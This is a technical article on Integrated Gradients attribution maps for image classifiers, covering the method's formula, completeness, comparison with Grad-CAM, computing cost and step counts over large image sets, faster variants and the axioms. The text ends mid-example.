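# Integrated Gradients on Large Image Sets: Computing Cost, Critiques and the Difficulty of Evaluating Pixel-Level Maps

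## What Integrated Gradients computes, and how pixel maps differ from layer maps

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a single input. For a network that classifies images, it scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. The scores form an array the size of the image, called an attribution map, usually viewed as a heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. One of the image models grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the example they show, the scores concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and the researchers suggested that retina specialists could use such maps when deciding borderline cases.

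Some attribution maps are much coarser than those of IG. Grad-CAM, another common method, scores the cells of a grid over the image, often only seven cells by seven. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for microscope slides, reports that IG takes substantially more computation than Grad-CAM. Fine detail does not explain the difference, because the review groups the saliency map, which also scores single pixels, with Grad-CAM as a method that takes little computation. IG takes more because it repeats one calculation at many points, as its formula shows.

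### An image classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into scores. A common input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities at each of 50,176 positions. The network sends these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new array of numbers, its activations, from the array before it. In a convolutional network, most layers keep the layout of the image, so an activation near the top left of a layer depends mainly on pixels near the top left of the image. Each such layer holds many grids of activations, called channels, and each channel responds to its own kind of pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or part of an object in the late ones.

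The networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), known as ResNets, are a standard example. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages each channel over the whole grid, and a final layer combines the averages into 1,000 scores, one for each class of object in the ImageNet photograph collection. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for an output between 0 and 1, while Grad-CAM starts from the logit.

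Computing the score from the image is called a forward pass. The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A program finds the slopes with a backward pass, which starts at the score and works back through the layers to the image, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. One backward pass gives all the slopes, so a gradient method does not have to process the pixels one by one.

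The simplest pixel-level map is the saliency map, or plain gradient, which uses only the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the absolute values of the three colour slopes at each position and keeps the largest. One forward pass and one backward pass give a score for all 50,176 positions.

### Where the plain gradient fails

A slope describes what happens close to the image at hand, and an important pixel can have a slope of zero there. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network so small that it has one input:

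f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the function f rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, is x = 0. The output rises from f(0) = 0 at the baseline to f(2) = 1 at the input, and since x is the only variable, it must account for the whole rise. Yet the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the plain gradient gives x a score of 0. Multiplying the slope by the input, a common variant, also gives 0.

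This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in full-sized networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, on a series of images that runs from the baseline to the complete photograph. The output for the correct class rises early in the series and then hardly changes, so little slope remains at the complete photograph, even though the network depends on what is in the picture. Softmax adds to the flattening, because the slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

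### The Integrated Gradients formula

IG replaces the slope at the image with the average slope along the way to the image. For the i-th input number, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's output for one chosen class, x is the image as a list of numbers, and xᵢ is the i-th number. The baseline image x′, with i-th number x′ᵢ, is often plain black, and the map depends on this choice. The variable α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position along the straight line from baseline to image. With a black baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is the photograph with every intensity reduced to 30 percent of its value. The fraction ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to the i-th number, taken at each of these in-between images, and the integral from 0 to 1 is the average of those slopes. The factor in front, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is called the input multiplier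 and depends on the image and the baseline but not on the model.

For the one-input network, the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and the input multiplier is 2 − 0 = 2. So IG = 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

No program can evaluate the slope at infinitely many points. In practice the integral becomes a sum over m points, or steps:

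IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ [∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

With m = 5, the one-input network needs its slope at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.4, and the score comes to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With m = 51, the first 25 points lie on the climbing part, and the score is 2 × 25/51, or about 0.98. For any odd m the result is 1 − 1/m, so the error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. (An even m would put one point exactly on the bend at x = 1, where the slope has no single value.)

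Every step requires a forward and a backward pass on its own in-between image, so the computation IG needs grows with the number of steps. Katakam (2026) uses 50 steps in *AGOP as Explanation*, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200.

### Completeness

That the score of the one-input network came out equal to the rise in its output was no accident. For nearly any network that people build, the exact IG scores satisfy

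Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all input numbers, of each slope times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of that rate is the total change, F(x) − F(x′). Each input number's score is the integral of its own term in the sum, so the scores add up to the total change.

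A function with two inputs shows how Integrated Gradients (IG) differs from multiplying each slope by its input. For F = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 3. The slopes at the input are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Multiplying each slope by its input gives scores of 3 and 3, which add up to 6, twice the actual change in output. IG instead uses the average slopes along the straight path from the baseline, which are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Its scores are 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which add up to 3. Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the change in output, so scores of 3 and 0 would also satisfy it.

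Developers ordinarily use this property to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, and increasing the number of steps if the two differ by much. In the one-input example, the gap would be 0.2 at five steps and 0.02 at 51.

The total of the scores has to be checked before they are converted into an image. IG produces three scores per position, one for each colour, and adding them with their signs gives one score per position and leaves the total unchanged. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* then takes absolute values and caps the highest one percent so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colour scale. These steps are sensible for viewing, but they leave the displayed values without a meaningful sum.

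### Attributing to a layer

The derivation of IG works for any function with numerical inputs, so the inputs need not be pixels. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library organised around this idea, which implements attribution methods for PyTorch networks. Primary attribution divides the model's output among its inputs, which for an image are the pixel values, while layer attribution divides the output among the activations of a hidden layer. A third category, neuron attribution, explains one hidden activation in terms of the model's inputs. The PyTorch tutorial calls primary attribution "feature attribution".

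Applying an attribution method to a layer instead of the pixels means splitting the network in two at that layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) treats the first part as preprocessing and applies the method only to the second part, with the activations at the split as its input. IG is usually applied at the image itself and so explains the whole network, while Grad-CAM is usually applied after all the convolutional layers and explains only the short part that remains.

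Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because it combines information about whole objects with some information about where they are. The procedure begins with a forward pass, which produces the logit y of the chosen class and, on the way, the channels A¹, A², and so on of that layer. A backward pass then runs from y only as far as the layer, and gives the slope of y with respect to every activation Aᵏᵢⱼ, where k is the channel and i and j are the row and column in the grid. Next comes an average over the Z cells of each channel:

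wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The weight wₖ measures how strongly channel k as a whole pushes the class score up or down. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

For example, a layer might have two channels on a two-by-two grid. The first channel has an activation of 4 in the top left cell, the second has an activation of 2 in the bottom right cell, and all other activations are 0. If the channel weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −2 to 0, so only the top left cell is bright in the finished map. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes, but Captum leaves it off by default, according to its *Layer Attribution* documentation.

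Grad-CAM averages the slopes over each channel, so the map's spatial pattern comes entirely from the activations, and the slopes only set the weight of each channel. The slopes are taken at a single point, so Grad-CAM can suffer from saturation, as the plain gradient does. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) point out in *RSI-Grad-CAM* that starting from the logit avoids the flat region of softmax, but that slopes can still vanish in other layers.

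### The size of the two maps

L is the same size as the layer's grid. To display it over the photograph, a program upsamples it to the size of the image, filling in the values between cell centres by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the nearest cells. Captum's example upsamples an 8 by 8 map to 32 by 32 this way.

For standard networks the stretch is larger. *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) lists the layer sizes of the ResNet family, and in every version the last convolutional stage has a 7 by 7 grid. A pixel-level map of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 positions, 1,024 times as many as the 49 cells in the ResNet grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the last grid in the older VGG and AlexNet networks is 14 by 14, which gives 196 cells and a factor of 256.

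Upsampling hides this difference from the viewer. The upsampled map also has 50,176 coloured pixels, but they are interpolated from only 49 numbers, and the interpolation produces the soft edges of the bright areas. Lucas and colleagues describe IG maps as grainy and Grad-CAM maps as smooth, and some of that smoothness comes from the upsampling. The evidence behind a bright cell may also lie far outside its own block of pixels, because an activation in a late layer depends on a much wider part of the image, called its receptive field.

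An example from Selvaraju and colleagues shows what a coarse map leaves out. Their network labels an animal "tiger cat", and the Grad-CAM map locates the cat but is too coarse to show why the network predicted that kind of cat. When they multiply the map by a pixel-level gradient map, the cat's stripes become visible.

Layer maps are coarse only in their spatial resolution. The last stage of the 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 channels, so a layer method that scores every activation returns 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 scores, twice the number of pixel positions. Summing the scores across channels reduces the map to 49 values.

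### Passes and granularity

Attribution methods differ in how many passes through the network they need and in their granularity, meaning the size of the smallest region that receives its own score. These two properties vary independently, and methods exist with each combination. Comparing only IG and Grad-CAM can mislead because they differ in both.

| Method | Passes per image | Separate scores in the map (224 by 224 image, ResNet) |
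|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward, one backward | 50,176 |
| IG | One forward and one backward per step | 50,176 |
| Grad-CAM | One forward, one partial backward | 49 |
| IG at a late layer | One forward and one backward per step | 49 |

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* groups the methods by computation in the same way. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM each send one sample per image through the model, while IG and its layer variant each send one sample per image for every step. Katakam likewise puts the plain gradient and Grad-CAM at one unit of computation each and IG with 50 steps at 50 units.

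To apply IG at a late layer, as Lucas and colleagues describe, one runs the baseline image and the real image through the network and records the layer's activations for both. The path is the straight line between these two sets of activations. Each activation's score is its change from baseline to image times the average slope of the class score along the line, and summing over the channels gives a 7 by 7 map. Completeness still holds because the two ends of the line produce the same outputs as the two images. The baseline is harder to justify than it was for pixels. A black image can plausibly represent an empty picture, but Lucas and colleagues ask what set of activations could mean that a feature is absent.

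Integrated Gradients needs only one step in a common case, when it attributes a ResNet's logit to the activations from the last convolutional stage. The network computes the logit from these activations with an average and a weighted sum. Both are linear, so the logit's gradient is the same at every point on the path, and one step gives the same answer as 200. The resulting map is the Grad-CAM map with the baseline's activations subtracted and the negative values kept. Many steps are needed again for an earlier layer, or for the softmax probability instead of the logit, because the function is then nonlinear.

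In another family of methods, finer maps take more computation. Feature ablation replaces one part of the image at a time with a baseline value and records the change in the output, which according to Captum requires one forward pass per part. A 224 by 224 image needs 49 passes for blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and 50,176 for single pixels. IG takes the same number of passes at either resolution because each backward pass returns the gradients for all the pixels.

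## What attribution costs over a large image set

For a set of N images, Integrated Gradients (IG) with m steps runs N × m interpolated images forward and backward through the network, while Grad-CAM runs only N images, according to Captum's comparison matrix. Captum's IG function uses 50 steps by default.

ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers often compare attribution methods, holds 50,000 photographs. Computing one Integrated Gradients map per photograph at 50 steps takes 2.5 million forward passes and as many backward passes. At 200 steps it takes 10 million of each. Grad-CAM takes 50,000 of each, and its backward passes are short. These figures assume that the user explains one class per image. A map for a second class needs another backward pass at every step, although both classes can share the forward pass.

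A larger photograph makes every pass slower, but it slows Grad-CAM's passes too.

### How many steps are enough

Published step counts differ widely. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it is highly nonlinear. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives 200 to 1,000 steps as the typical range and estimates that an explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as a single forward pass. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses 200 steps for photographs.

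The right number depends on how abruptly the slopes change along the path, and nobody can read that off the network in advance. Users therefore rely on the completeness check, which compares the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′). Dividing the gap by that difference gives a relative error:

relative error = |Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured it for InceptionV3, a convolutional classifier, on the roughly 40,000 ImageNet validation images that the network classifies correctly. With evenly spaced points the error was 71 percent at 16 steps, 37 percent at 32, 17 percent at 64 and 6.6 percent at 128. So even 128 steps missed the 5 percent that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and 50 evenly spaced steps would leave an error somewhere between 17 and 37 percent. (Captum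 by default places its points by a different rule, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, so its error at 50 steps need not be the same.)

A large relative error shows that the steps are too few. A small one proves much less, because errors in different pixels can cancel in the total. A function of two inputs makes this plain:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁² + x₂ − x₂²

Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2. Along the path, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so the slopes are 1 + 2α for x₁ and 1 − 2α for x₂. The exact scores are the averages of these slopes between α = 0 and α = 1, which are 2 and 0. With two steps, at α = 0.5 and α = 1, the computed scores are 2.5 and −0.5. Each is wrong by 0.5, but they still add up to 2. With a single step, the scores are 3 and −1, and the total is again 2. The completeness error is zero for any number of steps because the two slopes add up to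 2 at every point of the path.

Swain and Singhi state that the gap in the total can never exceed the sum of the pixels' absolute errors, so it gives only a lower bound on the true error. An image has 150,528 scores, so many errors can cancel. A user who wants to check the pixels themselves can double the number of steps, m, and compare the two maps. The finer sum reuses the m points of the coarser one, so doubling takes only m more passes. Checking a sample of the images is enough before choosing m for the whole set.

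How much accuracy a user needs depends on how the pixel scores will be used. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, computed IG maps of ImageNet images at several step counts and graded them with the insertion score, which restores pixels in the order of their IG scores and records how quickly the network's confidence returns. For InceptionV3, the insertion score rose only from 0.129 at 32 steps to 0.133 at 64 and 0.135 at 128. Between 32 and 128 steps, the completeness error that Swain and Singhi measured on the same network fell from 37 to 6.6 percent. The insertion score depends only on the order of the pixels, which probably settles at fewer steps than their values do. Thirty-two steps may therefore be enough to rank pixels by importance, but they are too few to report that a region accounts for 40 percent of the output.

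### From passes to hours

The time per pass depends on the processor, the network and the batching. Myana and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-101, a batch size of 64 and one 40 GB Nvidia A100 GPU. IG took 1.586 milliseconds per step on average. At that rate, 200 steps take 0.317 seconds per image, or 4.4 hours for 50,000 images.

Guided IG, a variant meant to produce less noisy maps, took 31.682 milliseconds per step in the same test. At 200 steps per image, it would need 88 hours for the 50,000 images. IG is faster because a program can compute all its in-between images in advance and send them through the network in batches. Guided IG determines its path as it goes, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first, so it can't compute the next point until it has the gradient at the current one. Each image then needs 200 passes one after another,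 and a modern processor is mostly idle when it handles one image at a time.

Myana and colleagues conclude that this makes Guided IG slower on any hardware. That holds for a single image, but in a large set each photograph's path is independent of the others, so a program can put the current points of 64 different images into one batch. Singhi and Kumari's running times suggest that batching recovers much of the lost time. They rewrote the code to work in batches and computed maps for ten networks with six methods, namely IG, Guided IG and Blur IG (whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one), each with and without a correction called IDGI. On one older Nvidia V100 processor with 16 GB of memory, a run at 128 steps took about 9 hours per method and network, varying only slightly between methods. Each run covered the 33,000 to 39,000 images that the network classified correctly.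 At 31.682 milliseconds per step, Guided IG would have needed about 40 hours for 36,000 images, even on a faster processor.

Nine hours for 36,000 images at 128 steps is about 7 milliseconds per step, more than four times the A100 figure for IG. The older processor accounts for part of the difference, and the average includes methods that require more computation per step than IG.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, timed whole explanations on a consumer graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, using the same number of steps for every path method. Their method, IG², builds its path by moving the image step by step towards a reference image of another class. The table scales each of the three sets of measurements to 50,000 images so that they can be compared.

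| Measured by | Processor | Method | Seconds per image | Hours for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myana and colleagues | A100 | IG, 200 steps | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Myana and colleagues | A100 | Blur IG, 200 steps | 1.9 | 26 |
| Myana and colleagues | A100 | Guided IG, 200 steps | 6.3 | 88 |
| Singhi and Kumari | V100 | Average of six methods, 128 steps | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| Zhuo and Ge | GTX 1080 Ti | Plain gradient | 0.13 | 1.8 |
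| Zhuo and Ge | GTX 1080 Ti | IG | 8.1 | 113 |
| Zhuo and Ge | GTX 1080 Ti | Guided IG | 37 | 514 |
| Zhuo and Ge | GTX 1080 Ti | IG² | 108 | 1,503 |

Rows from different processors show how much IG's running time depends on the set-up. For the same number of images, IG takes an afternoon in one row and nearly five days in another. These rows don't allow a fair comparison between methods.

Zhuo and Ge also timed KernelSHAP, which estimates the contribution of image regions by running the network on many combinations of present and absent regions. They divided each photograph into only 13 × 13 = 169 regions. KernelSHAP took 3,150 seconds per image, 387 times as long as IG, and produced a far coarser map. At that rate, 50,000 images would take about five years.

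Myana and colleagues also produced maps for three vision transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and use attention to relate the patches to one another. Their timings cover only the ResNet. IG sends the same number of in-between images through a transformer, but each step would take a different amount of time.

### What "scales poorly" means

The computing time for IG is proportional to the number of images. One million images at 200 steps would take 88 hours on one A100, but each image can be processed independently, so twenty A100s would finish in 4.4 hours. The steps within each image are also independent until the program adds up their gradients.

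The difficulty is the constant factor of 200, which comes entirely from the integration. At the same rate per pass, a method that needs one full pass per image would process the million images in about 26 minutes on a single processor, and Grad-CAM should take less time because it skips most of the backward pass.

IG's running time, as a multiple of the plain gradient's, can be smaller than the number of steps. In Zhuo and Ge's measurements, IG took 63 times as long as the plain gradient, although they list 500 steps as their setting for ImageNet. Batching is the likely reason, since a single image leaves much of a processor unused and the first extra interpolated images add almost no time. Bhat and Raychowdhury plotted running time against step count and found that the usual counts lie beyond the bend in the curve, where each further step adds time. With a large image set, a program can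 fill the processor with different images even for the plain gradient, so the ratio moves back towards the step count.

### Storage

Resolution does affect storage. At 4 bytes per value, IG maps with three colour channels take 50,000 × 150,528 × 4 bytes, or about 30 GB. Summing the three channels at each position reduces this to about 10 GB. Maps of 7 by 7 cells take 50,000 × 49 × 4 bytes, or about 10 MB. For a million images, the three-channel maps take about 600 GB and the 7 by 7 maps about 200 MB.

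The number of steps doesn't affect these sizes, because a program keeps only the finished map, but it does affect working memory. Captum's matrix lists IG's memory use as proportional to steps times examples times features, which is what a program needs if it holds every in-between image at once. A program that processes the steps in smaller batches and adds each batch of gradients to a running total needs much less memory.

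### Baselines, noise and evaluation

The counts so far assume one baseline and one run per image, but many studies use more. Averaging the maps from ten baselines takes ten times as many passes. IG² takes about 20 times as many gradients as IG, because it computes two per step, one to build the path and one to integrate along it, and Zhuo and Ge average over about ten reference images. It took only 13 times as long as IG to run, since the references can share a batch.

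Noise averaging is another common addition. Captum's NoiseTunnel makes several copies of the image with random noise added, runs the chosen attribution method on each, and combines the maps, usually to smooth out speckle. With S copies and m steps, each image needs S × m passes. At 50 copies and 200 steps, that is 10,000 passes per image and 500 million for the 50,000 images, which would take about nine days on the A100.

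To limit computation, Myana and colleagues held the total at 200 passes when they combined noise averaging with path methods, using ten noisy copies of 20 steps each. They consider 20 steps the minimum for a reliable sum. That may be too few, since evenly spaced points on InceptionV3 left a completeness error of 71 percent at 16 steps and 37 percent at 32. Averaging over noisy copies would not remove this error, because if every copy has too few points in the same stretch of the path, the copies tend to have the same error.

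Evaluating the maps added to the 9 hours that Singhi and Kumari needed, on average, to compute them for each method and network. One family of tests that restore pixels took another 90 minutes, and the insertion score took 70. With ten networks and six methods, or 60 combinations, these averages imply about 540 hours of attribution and 160 hours of evaluation, a total of 29 days on their single processor. They lacked the computing power to include one network, or to include Guided IG in their experiments with different step counts.

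Some evaluations need far more computation. A stability test checks whether tiny changes to an image alter its map, so it has to compute a new map for every changed copy. Myana and colleagues calculate that a small test, with 100 images, 50 changed copies of each and 200 steps per map, takes a million forward and backward passes. They propose estimating the noise in a single map instead, which takes little computation, but warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful map. Removal tests that retrain the network after deleting pixels add whole training runs.

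### Placing the points where the output changes

Evenly spaced steps waste computation because the model's output saturates. In an example from Bhat and Raychowdhury, InceptionV3 gives the correct class for a photograph of a chameleon a probability of 0.89, but the probability is already 0.83 at α = 0.25. Three quarters of the steps therefore fall where the probability changes little.

Bhat and Raychowdhury's remedy first divides each image's path into a few equal intervals and runs a forward pass at each boundary to measure how much the class probability changes across each interval. It then allocates steps in proportion to the square root of that change, spaces them evenly within each interval, and adds up the results. If four intervals show changes of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so a budget of 40 steps divides into 20, 10, 5 and 5. Allocating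 steps in proportion to the changes themselves would give the first interval 29 steps and the last two fewer than 2 each. Bhat and Raychowdhury took the square root because this simpler rule gave too few steps to intervals with small changes.

They compared the scheme with even spacing on InceptionV3, using a TITAN Xp GPU and a batch size of 16. To reduce the completeness gap to 0.02, the scheme needed 2.7 times fewer steps and ran 2.6 times faster. For a gap of 0.005, both figures were 3.6. The survey took between 0.2 and 3.2 percent of the running time. Results were worse with more than eight intervals because some intervals again received almost no steps. If the same gains held for the ResNet on the A100, the running time would fall from 4.4 hours to between 1.2 and 1.7. However, these gains were measured at equal completeness gaps, which do not guarantee that the pixel attributions are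 equally accurate.

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, chooses the points once per network instead of once per image. It places them to reduce the error of the sum, which uses the slope at the left end of each interval for the whole interval. Over a short interval of width h, the error is about ½|g′|h², where g′ is the rate at which the slope changes. Adding up these errors gives an approximate upper bound on the total error, which is smallest when the points are closest together where the slope changes fastest. In a stretch where the slope changes four times as fast, the points should be about twice as close.

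To find those stretches, RiemannOpt computes gradients at 128 evenly spaced points for 200 images, averages their rate of change over pixels and images, and searches for the set of points that minimises the bound. For IG on InceptionV3, the gradients change fastest around α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Plots for individual images had similar shapes, which justifies using one set of points for all of them. The preparation takes 200 × 128 = 25,600 passes, less than 1 percent of the passes that 50,000 images need at 64 steps.

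The abstract of the paper speaks of a fourfold saving, but that figure belongs to Blur IG. With 16 optimised points Blur IG reached a relative error of 0.269, and with 64 evenly spaced points 0.268. The gains for plain IG are smaller:

| Steps | IG, evenly spaced | IG with RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Sixteen optimised points do slightly worse than 32 evenly spaced ones, so the saving is a little less than twofold. At 128 steps there is almost no saving. Bhat and Raychowdhury found the opposite trend, with the largest saving at the strictest tolerance. The difference may arise because their scheme fits the steps to each image, but they also measured error as an absolute gap in probability, while Swain and Singhi used a relative one.

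Swain and Singhi describe an earlier method, ExactLine, which computes the integral exactly for networks whose operations are all piecewise linear. For a large model, it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image, 70 times as many as a sum with 200 steps. It doesn't work for networks that use attention or certain kinds of normalisation.

### Networks that need only one pass

The integral becomes trivial if the slopes do not change along the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show how to build networks with this property. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and then adds a constant called a bias. Without the biases, and with ReLU activations and ordinary pooling, scaling the image scales the output by the same factor:

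F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the slope at αx equals the slope at x whenever α is positive. With a baseline of zero, every in-between image has the form αx, so all the slopes on the path are the same and the average is just the slope at the image:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a ReLU network with no bias terms and a baseline of zero, one forward and one backward pass give the exact scores. For example, let F = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with the input at (3, 1). The output is 5, the slopes are 2 and −1 everywhere on the path, and the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 5. Adding a bias of −2 gives F = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 2), which stays at 0 until α = 0.4 and then rises. The average slopes are now 1.2 and −0.6, so the exact scores are 3.6 and −0.6, which add up to the new output of 3. A single forward and backward pass at the image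 would still give 6 and −1.

At the A100 rate, one pass for each of the 50,000 images would take about 80 seconds in total, compared with 4.4 hours at 200 steps. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases had a surprisingly minor effect on accuracy in two application domains. Their intended use was the attribution prior, a term in the training objective that penalises a network for relying on unwanted features, such as the background of a photograph. This requires new attributions at every training step. They cite an earlier study in which computing them with IG made training take thirty times as long.

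The shortcut requires removing the network's biases, which produces a different function that has to be trained separately. The maps then explain that new function, so the shortcut does not speed up the explanation of an existing network. The proof also requires a baseline of exactly zero. Many image networks first subtract an average colour from every pixel, so zero represents that colour rather than black. Removing the biases from a vision transformer would not be enough, because its attention uses softmax, which does not scale with its input. For the same reason, the formula holds for a classifier's logit but not for its probability.

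### One random point per image

Sometimes a user wants an average over the whole set and not a map of each image, for example the mean score of each region in a collection of aligned face photographs. An unmodified network can then manage with one forward and one backward pass per image. For each image xₙ, the program draws a number αₙ at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and computes

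Gᵢ(xₙ, αₙ) = (xₙ,ᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + αₙ(xₙ − x′))/∂xᵢ

IG is the average of this quantity over all α, so the expected value of a single draw is the exact IG score. The mean of the draws over N images is therefore an unbiased estimate of their mean IG score, though any one estimate may be too high or too low.

Taking one draw per image estimates averages well but single images poorly. For the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose exact score is 1, a draw gives 2 on the rising half of the path and 0 on the flat half, so every draw is off by 1. Over 50,000 images with the same behaviour, the mean of the draws has a standard error of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. This takes 50,000 passes, compared with 2.5 million at 50 steps per image.

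When the images are a sample from a much larger collection, it is also best to use a fixed budget on more images, with one draw each, rather than on more draws per image. Let B be the variance of the exact scores between images, and V the average variance of a single draw within an image. With m independent draws for each of N images, the variance of the estimated mean is (B + V/m)/N. A budget of P passes allows N = P/m images, so the variance becomes (mB + V)/P, which is smallest at m = 1.

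For a map of a single image, regular spacing is a better choice than random sampling. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches for a weighted variant of IG in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. The typical error of random sampling falls with the square root of the number of samples, while the error of a regular sum over a smooth function falls in proportion to the number of steps. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many random samples but only twice as many regular steps. They tested these rates numerically on a simple function of three variables, not on an image classifier.

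Related methods already sample in this way. Captum's GradientSHAP adds noise to the image, draws a baseline from a collection and computes the gradient at one random point between them. The user sets the number of samples per image. Expected Gradients also averages over baselines drawn from data. Its developers argued that one draw per image is enough during training because the errors average out over many training steps. Hesse and colleagues point out that scores from one draw no longer satisfy completeness, and they found that attribution priors based on such scores worked less well than priors based on exact ones.

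The estimate is also unbiased only when signed scores are averaged. Taking absolute values before averaging, as many programs do for display, introduces an error that adding more images does not remove. In the function x₁ + x₁² + x₂ − x₂², for example, the slope with respect to x₂ runs from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the image, and the exact score for x₂ is 0. The absolute values of single draws average 0.5, so over a large enough set x₂ would appear to matter.

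## What the proofs guarantee and what they rule out

Integrated Gradients (IG) requires extra passes, but its scores have proven mathematical properties. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy these properties, which they call axioms, because they could not think of an experiment that reliably judged attribution methods. A map may look wrong because the method is at fault, because the network relies on something odd, or because the experiment used an unnatural image. An axiom concerns only the method, so a proof that IG satisfies it holds for every network and every image.

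### The axioms

In this table a feature is one of the input numbers, such as the red intensity of one pixel.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If image and baseline differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score. |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output has a score of zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores. |
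| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two are equal in the image and equal in the baseline, their scores are equal. |

IG satisfies all six axioms. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a) because of saturation. For IG, sensitivity (a) follows from completeness. If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the unchanged features score zero, so the changed feature receives the whole difference in output.

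Implementation invariance excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit back through the network by rules of their own. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

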